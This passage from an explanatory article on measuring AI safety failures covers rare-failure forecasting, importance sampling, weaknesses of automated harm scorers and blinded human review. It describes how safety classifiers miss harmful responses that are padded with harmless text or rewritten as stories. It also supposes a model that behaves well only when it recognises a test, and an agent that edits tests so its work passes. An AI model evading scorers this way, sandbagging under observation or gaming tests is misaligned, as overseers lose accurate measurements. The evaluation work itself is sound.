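The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum of their scores follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this scale. They support this assumption with an analogy to how language models improve during training and with the fit to their data, but they don't prove it.

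For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a failure rate above 0.1% and the worst has a rate of 1%. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −3 and −2, so a tenfold increase in the number of requests moves the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a failure rate of about 4.6% (10^−1.33), and the worst of 100,000 a rate of about 13%. If the worst request had failed 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, the same calculation would give only 4.4% for 100,000. A forecast based on so few requests depends heavily on which ones the test happened to include.

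A high failure rate on one request is not the only danger. When n people each make a different request once, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

which can be close to 1 even if every p is tiny. Jones and colleagues forecast this aggregate risk by drawing rates from the observed distribution and, for the rarest cases, from the extended line.

Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 questions meant to draw out harmful information. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each before safety training. In most of the experiments, the team defined a "failure" as one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability directly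 from the token probabilities. This method takes little compute, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words.

The forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses involved very small probabilities, and the average error was below 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 questions had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

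Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether a risk needs attention before release, but they are too rough to support a statement like "fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses will fail". The forecasts performed better in a smaller experiment that judged whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the team correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any question would have a failure rate above one half.

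### Sampling where failures are likely

The alternative to extrapolation is to make failures common enough to count. In importance sampling, the tester deliberately chooses too many inputs that are likely to fail and then gives each failure a weight that undoes this choice. If P(z) is the probability of input z in the population that the claim concerns, and Q(z) its probability in the test, the estimate from M runs is

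estimated failure rate = (1/M) × Σ fᵢ × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose 1% of email requests belong to a risky group on which the model fails 1% of the time, and on the other 99% it fails once in 100,000 runs. The overall failure rate is about 0.011%, so 10,000 ordinary runs would show about one failure. A tester who takes half the runs from the risky group can expect about 50 failures. Each is weighted by the group's share of real requests divided by its share of the test, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.01%. Without the weights, the tester would report 0.5%.

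The estimate is correct on average only if every input that can fail has some chance of being in the test. If the tester drops the ordinary requests, the estimate leaves out their failures. Even if the tester keeps them, a single failure among them would triple the estimate, because each has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The chance of such a failure here is about 5%.

Testers seldom know the risky group in advance. Kim and colleagues find it with the cross-entropy method. They use templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. They first sample all versions equally, then in each later round make the names and numbers that occurred in failures more likely. After ten rounds, they mix some equal sampling back in so that no version has a probability near zero.

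The method works when failures are concentrated. In three examples, one for each model tested, a single value in the template accounted for 81% to 86% of all failures. For instance, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly made a multiplication error when the fraction in one problem was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many runs as equal sampling to produce an equally narrow interval. It usually cut the number of runs by more than half, but it saved almost none where failures were spread out. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b were both more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed more than twice as often (0.061% of the time, compared with 0.025%).

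These gains may not carry over to safety tests. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong, which filters out occasional errors. The template with the 156-fold gain used the majority of 16 answers. With four answers, the gain was about 1, meaning almost no improvement. A safety tester usually needs to count a harmful response even if the other 15 are refusals, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well without majority votes. They also compared many settings and chose the most efficient ones whose intervals had the right coverage. They could check coverage against a nearly exact failure rate, which a tester with a new problem would not have.

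Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a single request. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. The results matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and token probabilities, so a developer can use it more easily than an outside tester.

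When failures vary in severity, a tester can also estimate the probability of severe ones in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write a small probability as a product of larger ones. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, the fourth level has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. At each stage, they generate new prompts close to the ones that reached the previous level. Their examples are excessively long and repetitive responses, which are easy to measure on a scale. The method doesn't work with pass or fail marks, which have no intermediate levels.

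Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation tests models on realistic conversations, but according to Eshra and colleagues, it cannot measure sufficiently rare events precisely.

### Which items deserve the extra runs

A tester who wants to fix failures needs to find them but may not need to know how common they are. Broadwater and Broadwater ran each prompt five times, and Qwen never failed on 4,923 of them. It failed on 790 of these in the separate test of 150 runs. They asked whether the five-run results could show which of the 4,923 prompts to test further.

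A program trained only on the short test used each prompt's wording and meaning to estimate how likely it was to fail. The program scored each prompt without having seen others with the same intent. Running the highest-scoring 10% of unresolved prompts would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random selection of the same size. For Qwen, the much simpler method of ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well, finding 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.54 times for the trained program.

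In the email test, this would mean giving extra runs first to requests that resemble the ones with failures. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low score is no evidence that a prompt is safe. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, since the judge agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 responses.

Among the highest-ranked tenth of Qwen's prompts, 40.8% failed at least once in 150 runs. This figure does not estimate the model's failure rate, because the program chose those prompts as likely to fail. Among all the unresolved prompts, the figure was 16.0%. Both figures are also shares of prompts, whereas the failure rate is a share of responses, so a prompt that fails once in 150 runs counts as much as one that fails 100 times.

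A tester can use the same ranking to estimate the overall failure rate by choosing some of the prompts at random. For example, the tester might give extra runs to the highest-ranked tenth of prompts and to a random tenth of the rest. Each failing response from the random group then counts ten times, because only a tenth of the lower-ranked prompts got extra runs. This makes the search for failures slightly less efficient, but the tester can now use the extra runs to estimate the rate across all the unresolved prompts.

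### When the forecast no longer applies

All these methods assume that the failure rates measured in the test also hold in use, and that the tester has the right mix of requests. If the mix changes in a known way, the tester can adjust the importance sampling weights. In the earlier example, if the risky group grows from 1% to 10% of requests, the overall failure rate rises from about 0.011% to 0.10%. But reweighting can't account for a kind of request that the test never included. Wording matters too. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewrites can change a request's failure rate by several powers of ten.

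Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and their test and deployment questions came from the same source. Their forecasts also covered only people who do not adapt. When someone learns from each refusal, their attempts are not independent and their chance of success is not fixed. If the chance stays at 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 but doubles after every 25 attempts, the probability is about 31%. A forecast fitted to the first few attempts would miss most of that increase.

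The error can be larger still if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes 99% of the test runs and never fails in those, but fails in 1% of the others. Its failure rate is then 0.01% in the test but 1% in real use, where there is no test to recognize. Even if the tester measured the test rate perfectly and extrapolated it correctly to a billion uses, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 100.

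Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real conversations after release. This would capture changes in what users ask and avoid many of the cues a model could use to recognize a test. But these data would come too late for the decision whether to release the model, and if a failure is severe enough, the developer may have needed to prevent even the first case.

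## How do automated scorers go wrong?

The formulas for intervals, items and rare failures treat every mark from the scorer as correct, but a scorer makes two kinds of mistake. It can mark a safe response as a failure (a false failure), which lowers its specificity, or mark a real failure as a pass (a false pass), which lowers its sensitivity. Specificity and sensitivity depend on the responses as well as on the scorer, so a scorer that works well on one model may work badly on another.

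### Four kinds of scorer

The table gives invented examples from the email test. In the second row, the model is an agent with access to a simulated email service.

| Scorer | Typical false failure | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule that passes any response containing "I can't help with that" | A refusal in other words: "That account is hers, so I won't do this" | "I can't help with that, but people usually do it like this", followed by working steps |
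| Final-state check that fails a run if the account's password has changed | The agent resets the password because the owner asked it to | The agent reads the owner's mail through a session she left open and changes nothing |
| Trained classifier | A guide for account owners that describes common tricks | Working steps in the form of a short story |
| Judge model with a rubric | A confident answer with invented steps that would not work | A working method that the rubric doesn't list |

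A keyword rule gives the same text the same verdict every time, but it checks only the wording. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warned their human labellers that a response's opening can mislead. A response that begins with "Sorry" is a failure if it goes on to give usable instructions, and one that begins with "Sure, here's how" is a pass if it never gives them. Early scorers often counted any answer without a refusal as harmful, even if it was useless. Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark (2024) partly to correct this.

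A final-state check examines the files, accounts or records that an agent leaves behind and ignores how they got that way. It works well when the harm is a lasting change, such as a deleted backup. It misses harm that leaves no trace, such as reading or copying private data, and it passes an agent that tried to break in but gave up when a tool crashed.

A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that learned from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. It can fail on text unlike those examples. A judge model receives the scoring criteria in its instructions, so the tester can change them without retraining it. It can still misjudge text because of its existing assumptions about harm, or because the criteria may be incomplete.

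### Responses in an unfamiliar style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the style of a response affects four trained classifiers. The test used 100 responses, half of them harmful according to the majority of three human annotators. Another model rewrote the responses in different styles while keeping the harmful content, and new human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the rewritten texts. In a separate experiment, the team left the responses unchanged and added harmless answers before and after them. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each classifier classified as harmless.

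| Classifier | Original text | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 50 |

WildGuard was the most accurate classifier on the original text, yet it passed every harmful response when the team added harmless text around each one. The HarmBench classifier withstood that change, but adding a long harmless text at the end doubled its false passes from 6 to 12. When the team made the added text even longer, the classifier missed 94% of the harmful responses. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6 false passes for stories could be chance, but HarmBench's increase from 6 to 18 is hard to explain that way.

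Eiras and colleagues present the added text as a deliberate attack on the scorer. But a model that surrounds its answers with long safety advice could have a similar effect, even if no one intends it. A tester who compares a terse model with a wordy one may then be measuring the effect of length on the scores.

Accuracy can hide this kind of error. WildGuard passed every padded response and was still 50% accurate, because only half of them were harmful. In the email test, where 4% of responses are true failures, a scorer that passed everything would be 96% accurate. A report has to give sensitivity and specificity separately to show the problem.

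These four classifiers date from 2024, but newer work suggests that the problem persists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways in which the responses in an attack test can differ from those on which developers checked the judge: they can involve a new attack, a new tested model or new requests. It also cites evidence that some models answer harmful requests with deliberately deceptive text that sounds dangerous, which judges can wrongly count as a safety failure. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports that the large audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges did only slightly better than a coin flip under typical attack conditions.

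### Error rates on 600 labelled responses

Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the errors a current judge makes on the kind of responses it has to score. Their leaderboard compares how well models from four companies resist jailbreaks that seek help with weapons or cyberattacks. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response from 0 to 1 on how far it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and what share of a rubric's harmful details it contains. A response counts as a failure only if the first two scores each reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5.

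The team's own red-teamers, who are not experts in the weapons concerned, labelled 600 responses by hand. Judged by their final labels, the scorer marked 8 of 354 safe responses as failures (2.3%) and passed 58 of 246 real failures (23.6%). Its specificity was therefore about 98% and its sensitivity about 76%.

| Domain | False failures | False passes | 95% interval for false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
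| Biological | 0 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 23% to 46% |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 | 14 of 52 (27%) | 17% to 40% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 | 11 of 48 (23%) | 13% to 37% |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 10% to 33% |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 | 5 of 44 (11%) | 5% to 24% |

The samples are too small to rank the domains. Even the gap between biology and cyber isn't significant after correcting for the ten possible pairs of domains. If the gap is real, though, it affects the leaderboard's main result, the number of "universal" jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

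Suppose a jailbreak works on all 72 biological requests, and the scorer misses a third of the failures at random. The scorer would catch 48 on average, and the jailbreak would reach the 54 needed to count as universal only about 8% of the time. In cyber, with 11% false passes, the same jailbreak would almost certainly qualify. Scorer errors may be part of the reason random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four main models. They can't be the whole explanation if responses to a very effective jailbreak are also easier to recognise as harmful. An expert's selection of jailbreaks produced ten universal biological ones against an older model, Grok 4.3.

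The overall figure of 23.6% also depends on how the team drew the sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team deliberately chose about equal numbers of responses that the scorer had marked as failures and as passes. Of the 194 responses from these models that the final scorer marked as failures, 188 were real failures. Of the 206 that it passed, 58 (28%) were real failures. If the scorer marked only 10% of responses as failures in a full test, and these shares stayed the same, 1,000 responses would contain about 97 failures that it caught and 253 that it missed, a false-pass rate of 72%. To estimate a scorer's sensitivity, a tester has to weight such a sample to match the mix of verdicts in the full test.

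Mistakes by human labellers also complicate the comparison. Their first labels disagreed with the scorer on 84 responses, and the team labelled these again without seeing the earlier verdicts. The new labels matched the scorer's in 18 cases, which reduced its false-pass rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. For GPT-5.5, the labellers had first found five failures that the scorer missed, but relabelling changed all five to passes. The team did not recheck the 516 responses on which the scorer and the first label agreed. Some of those labels may also be wrong, and correcting them would add to the scorer's errors, so the final error rates probably understate how often the scorer is wrong.

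Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard may miss jailbreaks but argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. The evidence is that the false-pass rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were close, at 21 of 85 (25%) and 37 of 161 (23%). The final labels contain no failures for the other two models in the sample, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the sample can't show what share of their failures the scorer would miss. The sample included no responses from the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

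The broad ranking is probably still right. Random samples of 100 responses each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 contained no failures, which puts each model's failure rate in the sampled attacks below about 3%. A small difference between two models on the leaderboard would be much less reliable.

### Why errors that differ between models are worse

Suppose version A of a model truly fails in 10% of runs and version B in 15%, and the scorer's specificity is 98% for both. The table shows the failure rates the tester would see.

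| Scorer's sensitivity | Version A (true rate 10%) | Version B (true rate 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for both | 10.8% | 15.2% |
| 50% for both | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| 90% for A, 50% for B | 10.8% | 9.2% |

When the scorer is equally bad on both versions, the gap between them shrinks but the order stays right. If it misses more failures from B, perhaps because B often answers in stories, B wrongly looks safer than A, and more runs make this error more convincing. With 1,000 independent runs of each version, the 1.6-point gap in the wrong direction is about 1.2 standard errors, and a careful tester would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 runs of each, it is nearly four standard errors, which looks like strong evidence that B is safer.

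Pal's results suggest that scorer errors vary this much between models. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Each model received every request once in plain form and once inside a published jailbreak. A classifier scored the responses, and one person checked about 80 per model.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.91 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which failed on 9.4% of the jailbreak requests, to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which failed on 70.8%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between kappa and the failure rate was −0.96.

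Kappa depends on how common failures are, but this dependence alone would produce the opposite pattern. If the classifier had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for every model, and the checked responses covered both kinds of request equally, kappa would be about 0.63 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The reported values correspond to about 1 disagreement in 80 responses for Gemini and 11 in 80 for Qwen.

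A likely reason is that weak models often give confused answers, which are hard to score. Under jailbreaks, 31.1% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses were neither a clear refusal nor clear help, compared with 0.6% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. With one reviewer and 80 responses, each kappa is uncertain. A second disagreement for Gemini would have lowered its kappa to about 0.8. The trend over 12 models is much harder to dismiss, but kappa doesn't show whether the classifier made the weak models look better or worse than they are.

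Safe responses wrongly marked as failures matter most for the safest models. On plain requests, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each had a measured failure rate of 1.8%, or about 7 of 400 responses. Pal points out that if the classifier wrongly marked slightly more than 1.8% of safe responses as failures, all seven could be mistakes. On the responses its developers used for validation, this type of classifier wrongly marked about 12% of the safe ones. That rate would have given each model nearly 50 failures, so the classifier must have been far more accurate on Pal's responses, presumably because plain refusals are easy to recognise. A classifier's published error rate therefore can't be assumed to hold on a new test.

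### Inconsistency and bias

A judge model can be inconsistent, as Larsen's was when it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical responses. The tester can reduce inconsistency by having the judge score each response several times. A judge can also be biased, meaning that it tends to be wrong about a certain kind of response, and repeated scoring does not remove this bias.

Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts improves accuracy only on responses the judge scores correctly more than half the time. Suppose a judge recognises a particular harmful response as a failure 80% of the time. The majority of five independent verdicts is then right 94% of the time. For a harmful response written as a story, the judge might be right only 40% of the time, and taking the majority of five would lower that to 32%.

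In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could improve the safety instructions given to Gemma 3, a family of small Google models. They drew five responses to each request, and a larger judge model classified each response five times at temperature 0 as "Allowed" or "Blocked". All five verdicts agreed in 99.79% of cases. Disagreement was more common for harmful requests (0.38%) than for harmless ones (0.04%).

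The extra verdicts therefore made almost no difference, since a majority vote could have changed the single-verdict result for at most about 0.2% of the responses. The figures support Dherin and colleagues' conclusion that their confidence intervals reflect variation in Gemma's responses and not noise in the judge. But the agreement doesn't show whether the judge is biased, because a judge that passed every harmful story would also give unanimous verdicts. Detecting that bias requires comparing the verdicts with reference labels.

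Responses without a verdict can matter more than split verdicts. The judge returned no valid verdict for 2.70% of responses, usually because of a formatting error, and the team left these out. The share was about 3% for the methods that add ordinary tokens to the safety instructions, which is roughly as large as the best reduction in harmful responses from one such method, 2.81 points. Dherin and colleagues argue that formatting errors are unrelated to the content of a request and so can't favour either side. That may be true, but the share was at most 0.95% for the methods that optimise the instructions as numbers instead of words, and this difference is large enough to make the missing responses worth checking by hand.

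A clearer definition in the judge's instructions may not fix bias either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, some general models and others built for safety. The judges could use new information in their instructions, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with the standards they already applied. In the email test, if the tester counts a general description of password theft as a failure, a judge that already treats such descriptions as harmless could keep passing them, even with the rule in its instructions.

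### When the definition matters more than the sampling error

How a scorer counts confused responses can change a failure rate considerably, as with the gibberish in Broadwater's tests. Pal's classifier could count a confused response as a failure if it contained fragments of harmful content. Pal then subtracted the share of confused responses, as if the classifier had wrongly counted all of them as failures. This lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's failure rate on jailbreak requests from 70.8% (with a sampling margin of about ±4.5 points) to 39.7%, and moved the model from the highest failure rate of the 12 models to the third highest.

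The same subtraction erased most of Llama-3.1-70B's apparent advantage over the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini. Phi's failure rate fell from 25.4% to 16.2%, while Llama's fell only from 17.4% to 15.3%. Pal describes this as a stress test, since some of the confused responses were probably never counted as failures. Large models failed less often than small ones under either definition, so that conclusion is safer than any claim about Phi.

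Stricter scoring can also change results for attacks that people thought they understood. Pal cites a case in which stricter scoring lowered one attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 93% to 69%.

The right definition of failure depends on the claim being tested. Timm and colleagues give the example of an attacker who asks for a script to overload a website and instead gets a working page for stealing passwords. Under their rules, this response is "not jailbroken" because it doesn't serve the attacker's goal. That label makes sense for measuring whether a jailbreak gives attackers what they want, but the same response is a failure if the claim is that the model doesn't help with cybercrime.

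In tests of agents, how testers treat cheating can matter just as much. An agent repairing a program might edit the tests that check it, and a final-state check would then record a success. Suppose that in 1,000 independent runs an agent repairs the program honestly in 600, edits the tests in 300 and gives up in 100. Its success rate is 90% if the runs with edited tests count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 86% if the tester leaves them out. The sampling margin on each figure is at most about ±3 points. The success rate here measures capability, but a safety tester faces the same choice whenever a model gets a good result by forbidden means.

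More runs would narrow the margin of error around each of these three rates but wouldn't determine which one to use. Where reasonable people would choose different definitions, the tester should report the result under each. If the tester keeps the full responses, this requires new scoring but no new runs.

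## How is a blinded human review carried out?

Testers check a scorer against reference labels, which usually come from people. People overlook passages, apply rules unevenly and tend to see what they expect. A blinded review can keep these mistakes from favoring the scorer or one of the models, though it can't prevent them all.

### The procedure

For the email test, a review could follow these steps:

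1. Write the rubric before anyone sees results. It has to settle borderline cases, such as a general account of password theft. A tester who decides these after learning which model gives such accounts can decide the result along with them. Reviewers can practice on about 20 responses that the tester then leaves out of the review.
2. Draw the sample with known probabilities. The tester might take all 60 responses that the scorer marked as failures and a random 140 of the 940 that it passed. Each sampled pass then stands for 940/140, or about 6.7, responses. If the test covers several models or conditions, the tester samples each separately, because scorer errors can differ between them.
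3. Remove the automated verdict, the model's name and the condition. Each response gets a random ID, and only a file that the reviewers can't open links the IDs to this information. Reviewers still need the request and the whole response.
4. Shuffle the responses, in a different order for each reviewer.
5. Have two people label every response independently and copy out the passage that decided each label.
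6. Compute their agreement before they discuss anything.
7. Give the disagreements to a third person, who sees neither the earlier labels nor the automated verdict. Mixing in some responses on which everyone agreed gives shared mistakes a chance to surface.
8. Store the final labels next to the first-round labels, never in place of them.

The tester compares the labels with the scorer's verdicts only after the reviewers have finished labeling. If the reviewers find the rubric unclear halfway through, the tester can revise it, but the reviewers must then relabel all the responses so that the early and late labels follow the same rules.

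### What each kind of blinding prevents

| What the tester hides | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The automated verdict | Reviewers defer to it on hard cases, so the scorer's errors enter the reference labels and the scorer looks more accurate than it is |
| The model's name | Reviewers give a model with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt |
| The condition | Reviewers who hope that a new safety instruction works read borderline responses more kindly when it is present |
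| The other reviewer's labels | The second reviewer follows the first, and their agreement no longer shows that the labels are reliable |
| The original order | Reviewers guess which block came from which model, or grow tired during one model's block |
| The share of marked failures in the sample | Reviewers aim for that share |

The best evidence for blinding comes from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded ones among patients who received the experimental treatment, and 18% fewer among control patients.

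The team compared the trials using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and the odds ratio is the odds under the experimental treatment divided by the odds in the control group. The unblinded odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded one (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors made treatments look better than they were. The effect varied a lot between trials, and in 6 of the 21 the unblinded result was no more favorable than the blinded one.

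A small number of wrong labels can cause a bias of this size. In the typical trial, relabelling 3% of the patients would have removed the difference. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each give 500 responses to the email requests, with 30 failures each. A reviewer who knows which version is new marks 10 of its borderline failures as passes. The new version now appears to fail in 4% of responses and the old one in 6%, an odds ratio of 0.65. Yet the reviewer has mislabelled only 1% of the 1,000 responses and would agree with a perfect blinded reviewer on the rest.

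Studies that compare blinded trials with different, unblinded trials find less exaggeration of treatment effects. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) found no evidence of an average difference, though it still recommends blinding as a safeguard. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* suggests one reason. When it pooled objective and subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, or practically no bias, and the exaggeration appeared only for subjective outcomes. An assessor's hopes have little influence on an objective outcome such as death. The paper's figure for subjective yes-or-no outcomes is the 0.64 from 2012, so it doesn't confirm that result independently.

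Comparisons within the same trial are more convincing because both assessors judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from these comparisons as moderately certain, and the evidence from comparisons between trials as less certain. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues repeated the within-trial comparison with 66 trials and found an average exaggeration of about 29%. These figures apply to safety tests only by analogy, since the assessors were judging patients, not text. But deciding whether a response gives "real help" is subjective, more like judging a wound than recording a death, and reviewers who work for a model's developer may have similar hopes for the result.

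Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out trials in which a blinded committee checked the verdicts of unblinded clinicians, partly because such committees often review only the recorded events. In a safety test, this would mean reviewing only the responses that the scorer marked as failures. Such a review can remove false failures but can't find false passes. If the scorer correctly marked 60 failures in the email test but missed another 60, reviewers would confirm all the marked failures without seeing the missed ones.

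### A review of 180 responses

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state to make a behavior more or less likely. The team steered two Llama 2 chat models towards and away from hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth). Three judge models then scored 918 responses from 0 to 10 for how strongly each response showed the behavior.

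To check the automated judges, the team collected both models' responses to ten prompts per behavior at three steering strengths, for a total of 180. Two volunteers who had no part in the experiments scored the responses using the same rubric as the judges and noted the evidence for each score. Each volunteer received the responses in a different order and did not see the model, the steering strength or the automated scores.

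The two volunteers' scores were within one point of each other for 82% of the responses. They differed by three points or more on 17 responses, and one of the paper's authors settled these under the same blinding. The final score for each of the other 163 was the average of the volunteers' two scores.

An outside adjudicator would have been better, because an author has an interest in the result. The blinding limits the harm, although strongly steered text may sound odd enough for the adjudicator to recognize it. The choice of which responses to settle was sound. It depended only on disagreement between the two people, not on disagreement with the judges, so the adjudication had no built-in tendency to make the judges look better.

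Gao and colleagues report the judges' agreement with the final human scores separately for each behavior:

| Behavior | Scores within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 78% | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | 82% | 0.93 |
| Refusal | 85% | 0.86 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale, penalizing large gaps more than small ones and correcting for agreement expected by chance. Refusal has the most scores within one point but the lowest kappa. This can happen when most responses get similar scores, because raters would then often agree by chance.

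The paper's claims concern changes in behavior, so the team also compared the change according to the judges with the change according to the people for each of the 12 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction. The two changes had the same sign in 10 of the 12 combinations. Each combination rests on only ten prompts, so chance may explain the two exceptions. Still, even when judges match people closely on single responses, they can occasionally disagree with them about whether an intervention helped.

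### Reopening only the disagreements

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) documents how its review went wrong at first. When a language model acts as an agent, other software reads its text and carries out the actions it requests. If a request is in a format the software doesn't recognize, the software records no action, and the model appears to have made no attempt. Wang and Sang counted these lost attempts with a classifier, a simple rule that looks for text shaped like a request to run a test.

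To check the classifier, one annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier had counted 40 of these outputs as attempts, and the sample deliberately included 28 near misses. The annotator and the classifier agreed on 85 outputs, which gives a kappa of 0.713. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the classifier had counted the output as an attempt and the annotator had not.

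Most of these were slips. In 11 cases, the annotator had apparently seen a block of code, assumed the output was a direct answer, and stopped reading before the attempt further down. In the twelfth, the review file had cut off the output before the attempt began. The team then reopened the 13 disagreements, showing only the passage that the classifier had matched. This second review changed 10 of the 13 labels to match the classifier's, which raised kappa to 0.936.

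Wang and Sang rightly reject the second figure as an estimate of reliability. When a reviewer rechecks only the disagreements, every label they change raises agreement. Deciding each of the 13 disagreements by coin toss would have raised kappa to about 0.86. Nobody rechecked the 85 outputs on which the annotator and the classifier agreed, although both could have missed an attempt in some of them.

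A second problem was that the annotator saw only the matched passage. This helped the annotator find text that was easy to overlook, but it also pointed to the classifier's evidence and hid the surrounding text. Seeing a machine's suggestion before deciding can influence a reviewer in a similar way.

The team therefore repeated the review. A second annotator, who saw neither the classifier's verdicts nor the first annotator's labels, labelled the same 98 outputs in full and in a new order. Under a rule the team had fixed in advance, a third person then settled all 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree, again without seeing any labels. This time the adjudicator disagreed with the classifier on 6 of the 15, compared with none of 13 in the first round.

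| Labels used to check the classifier | Share of its 40 positives that were real attempts |
|---|---|
| First annotator, before any adjudication | 70% |
| First annotator, after the one-sided adjudication | 95% |
| Second annotator alone | 97.5% |
| Final labels after the third person's adjudication | 90% |

The classifier's kappa against the final labels was 0.871 (95% interval 0.756 to 0.958). The paper's main count is the 80 lost attempts that the classifier found in 100 outputs from the largest model. If 90% of the classifier's positives are real, about 72 of those 80 were attempts. Nobody adjudicated the 83 outputs on which everyone agreed, so the final labels may still contain shared mistakes.

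The second review also shows how much the presentation of the text can affect agreement between annotators. The two annotators' kappa was 0.736 over all the outputs but 0.967 on the 62 that both saw in identical form. Part of that gap may arise because the outputs cut short in the first file were long, and long outputs are harder to label.

### One table, two verdicts on agreement

Suppose two reviewers label 100 responses from the email test:

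| | Reviewer B: failure | Reviewer B: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: failure | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewer A: pass | 2 | 95 |

They agree on 96 of the 100, so their raw agreement is 96%. But when nearly all responses are passes, two people who label carelessly will also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa calculates pₑ as if each reviewer handed out labels at random while keeping to their own failure rate. Both reviewers mark 3% of the responses as failures, so

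pₑ = 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942

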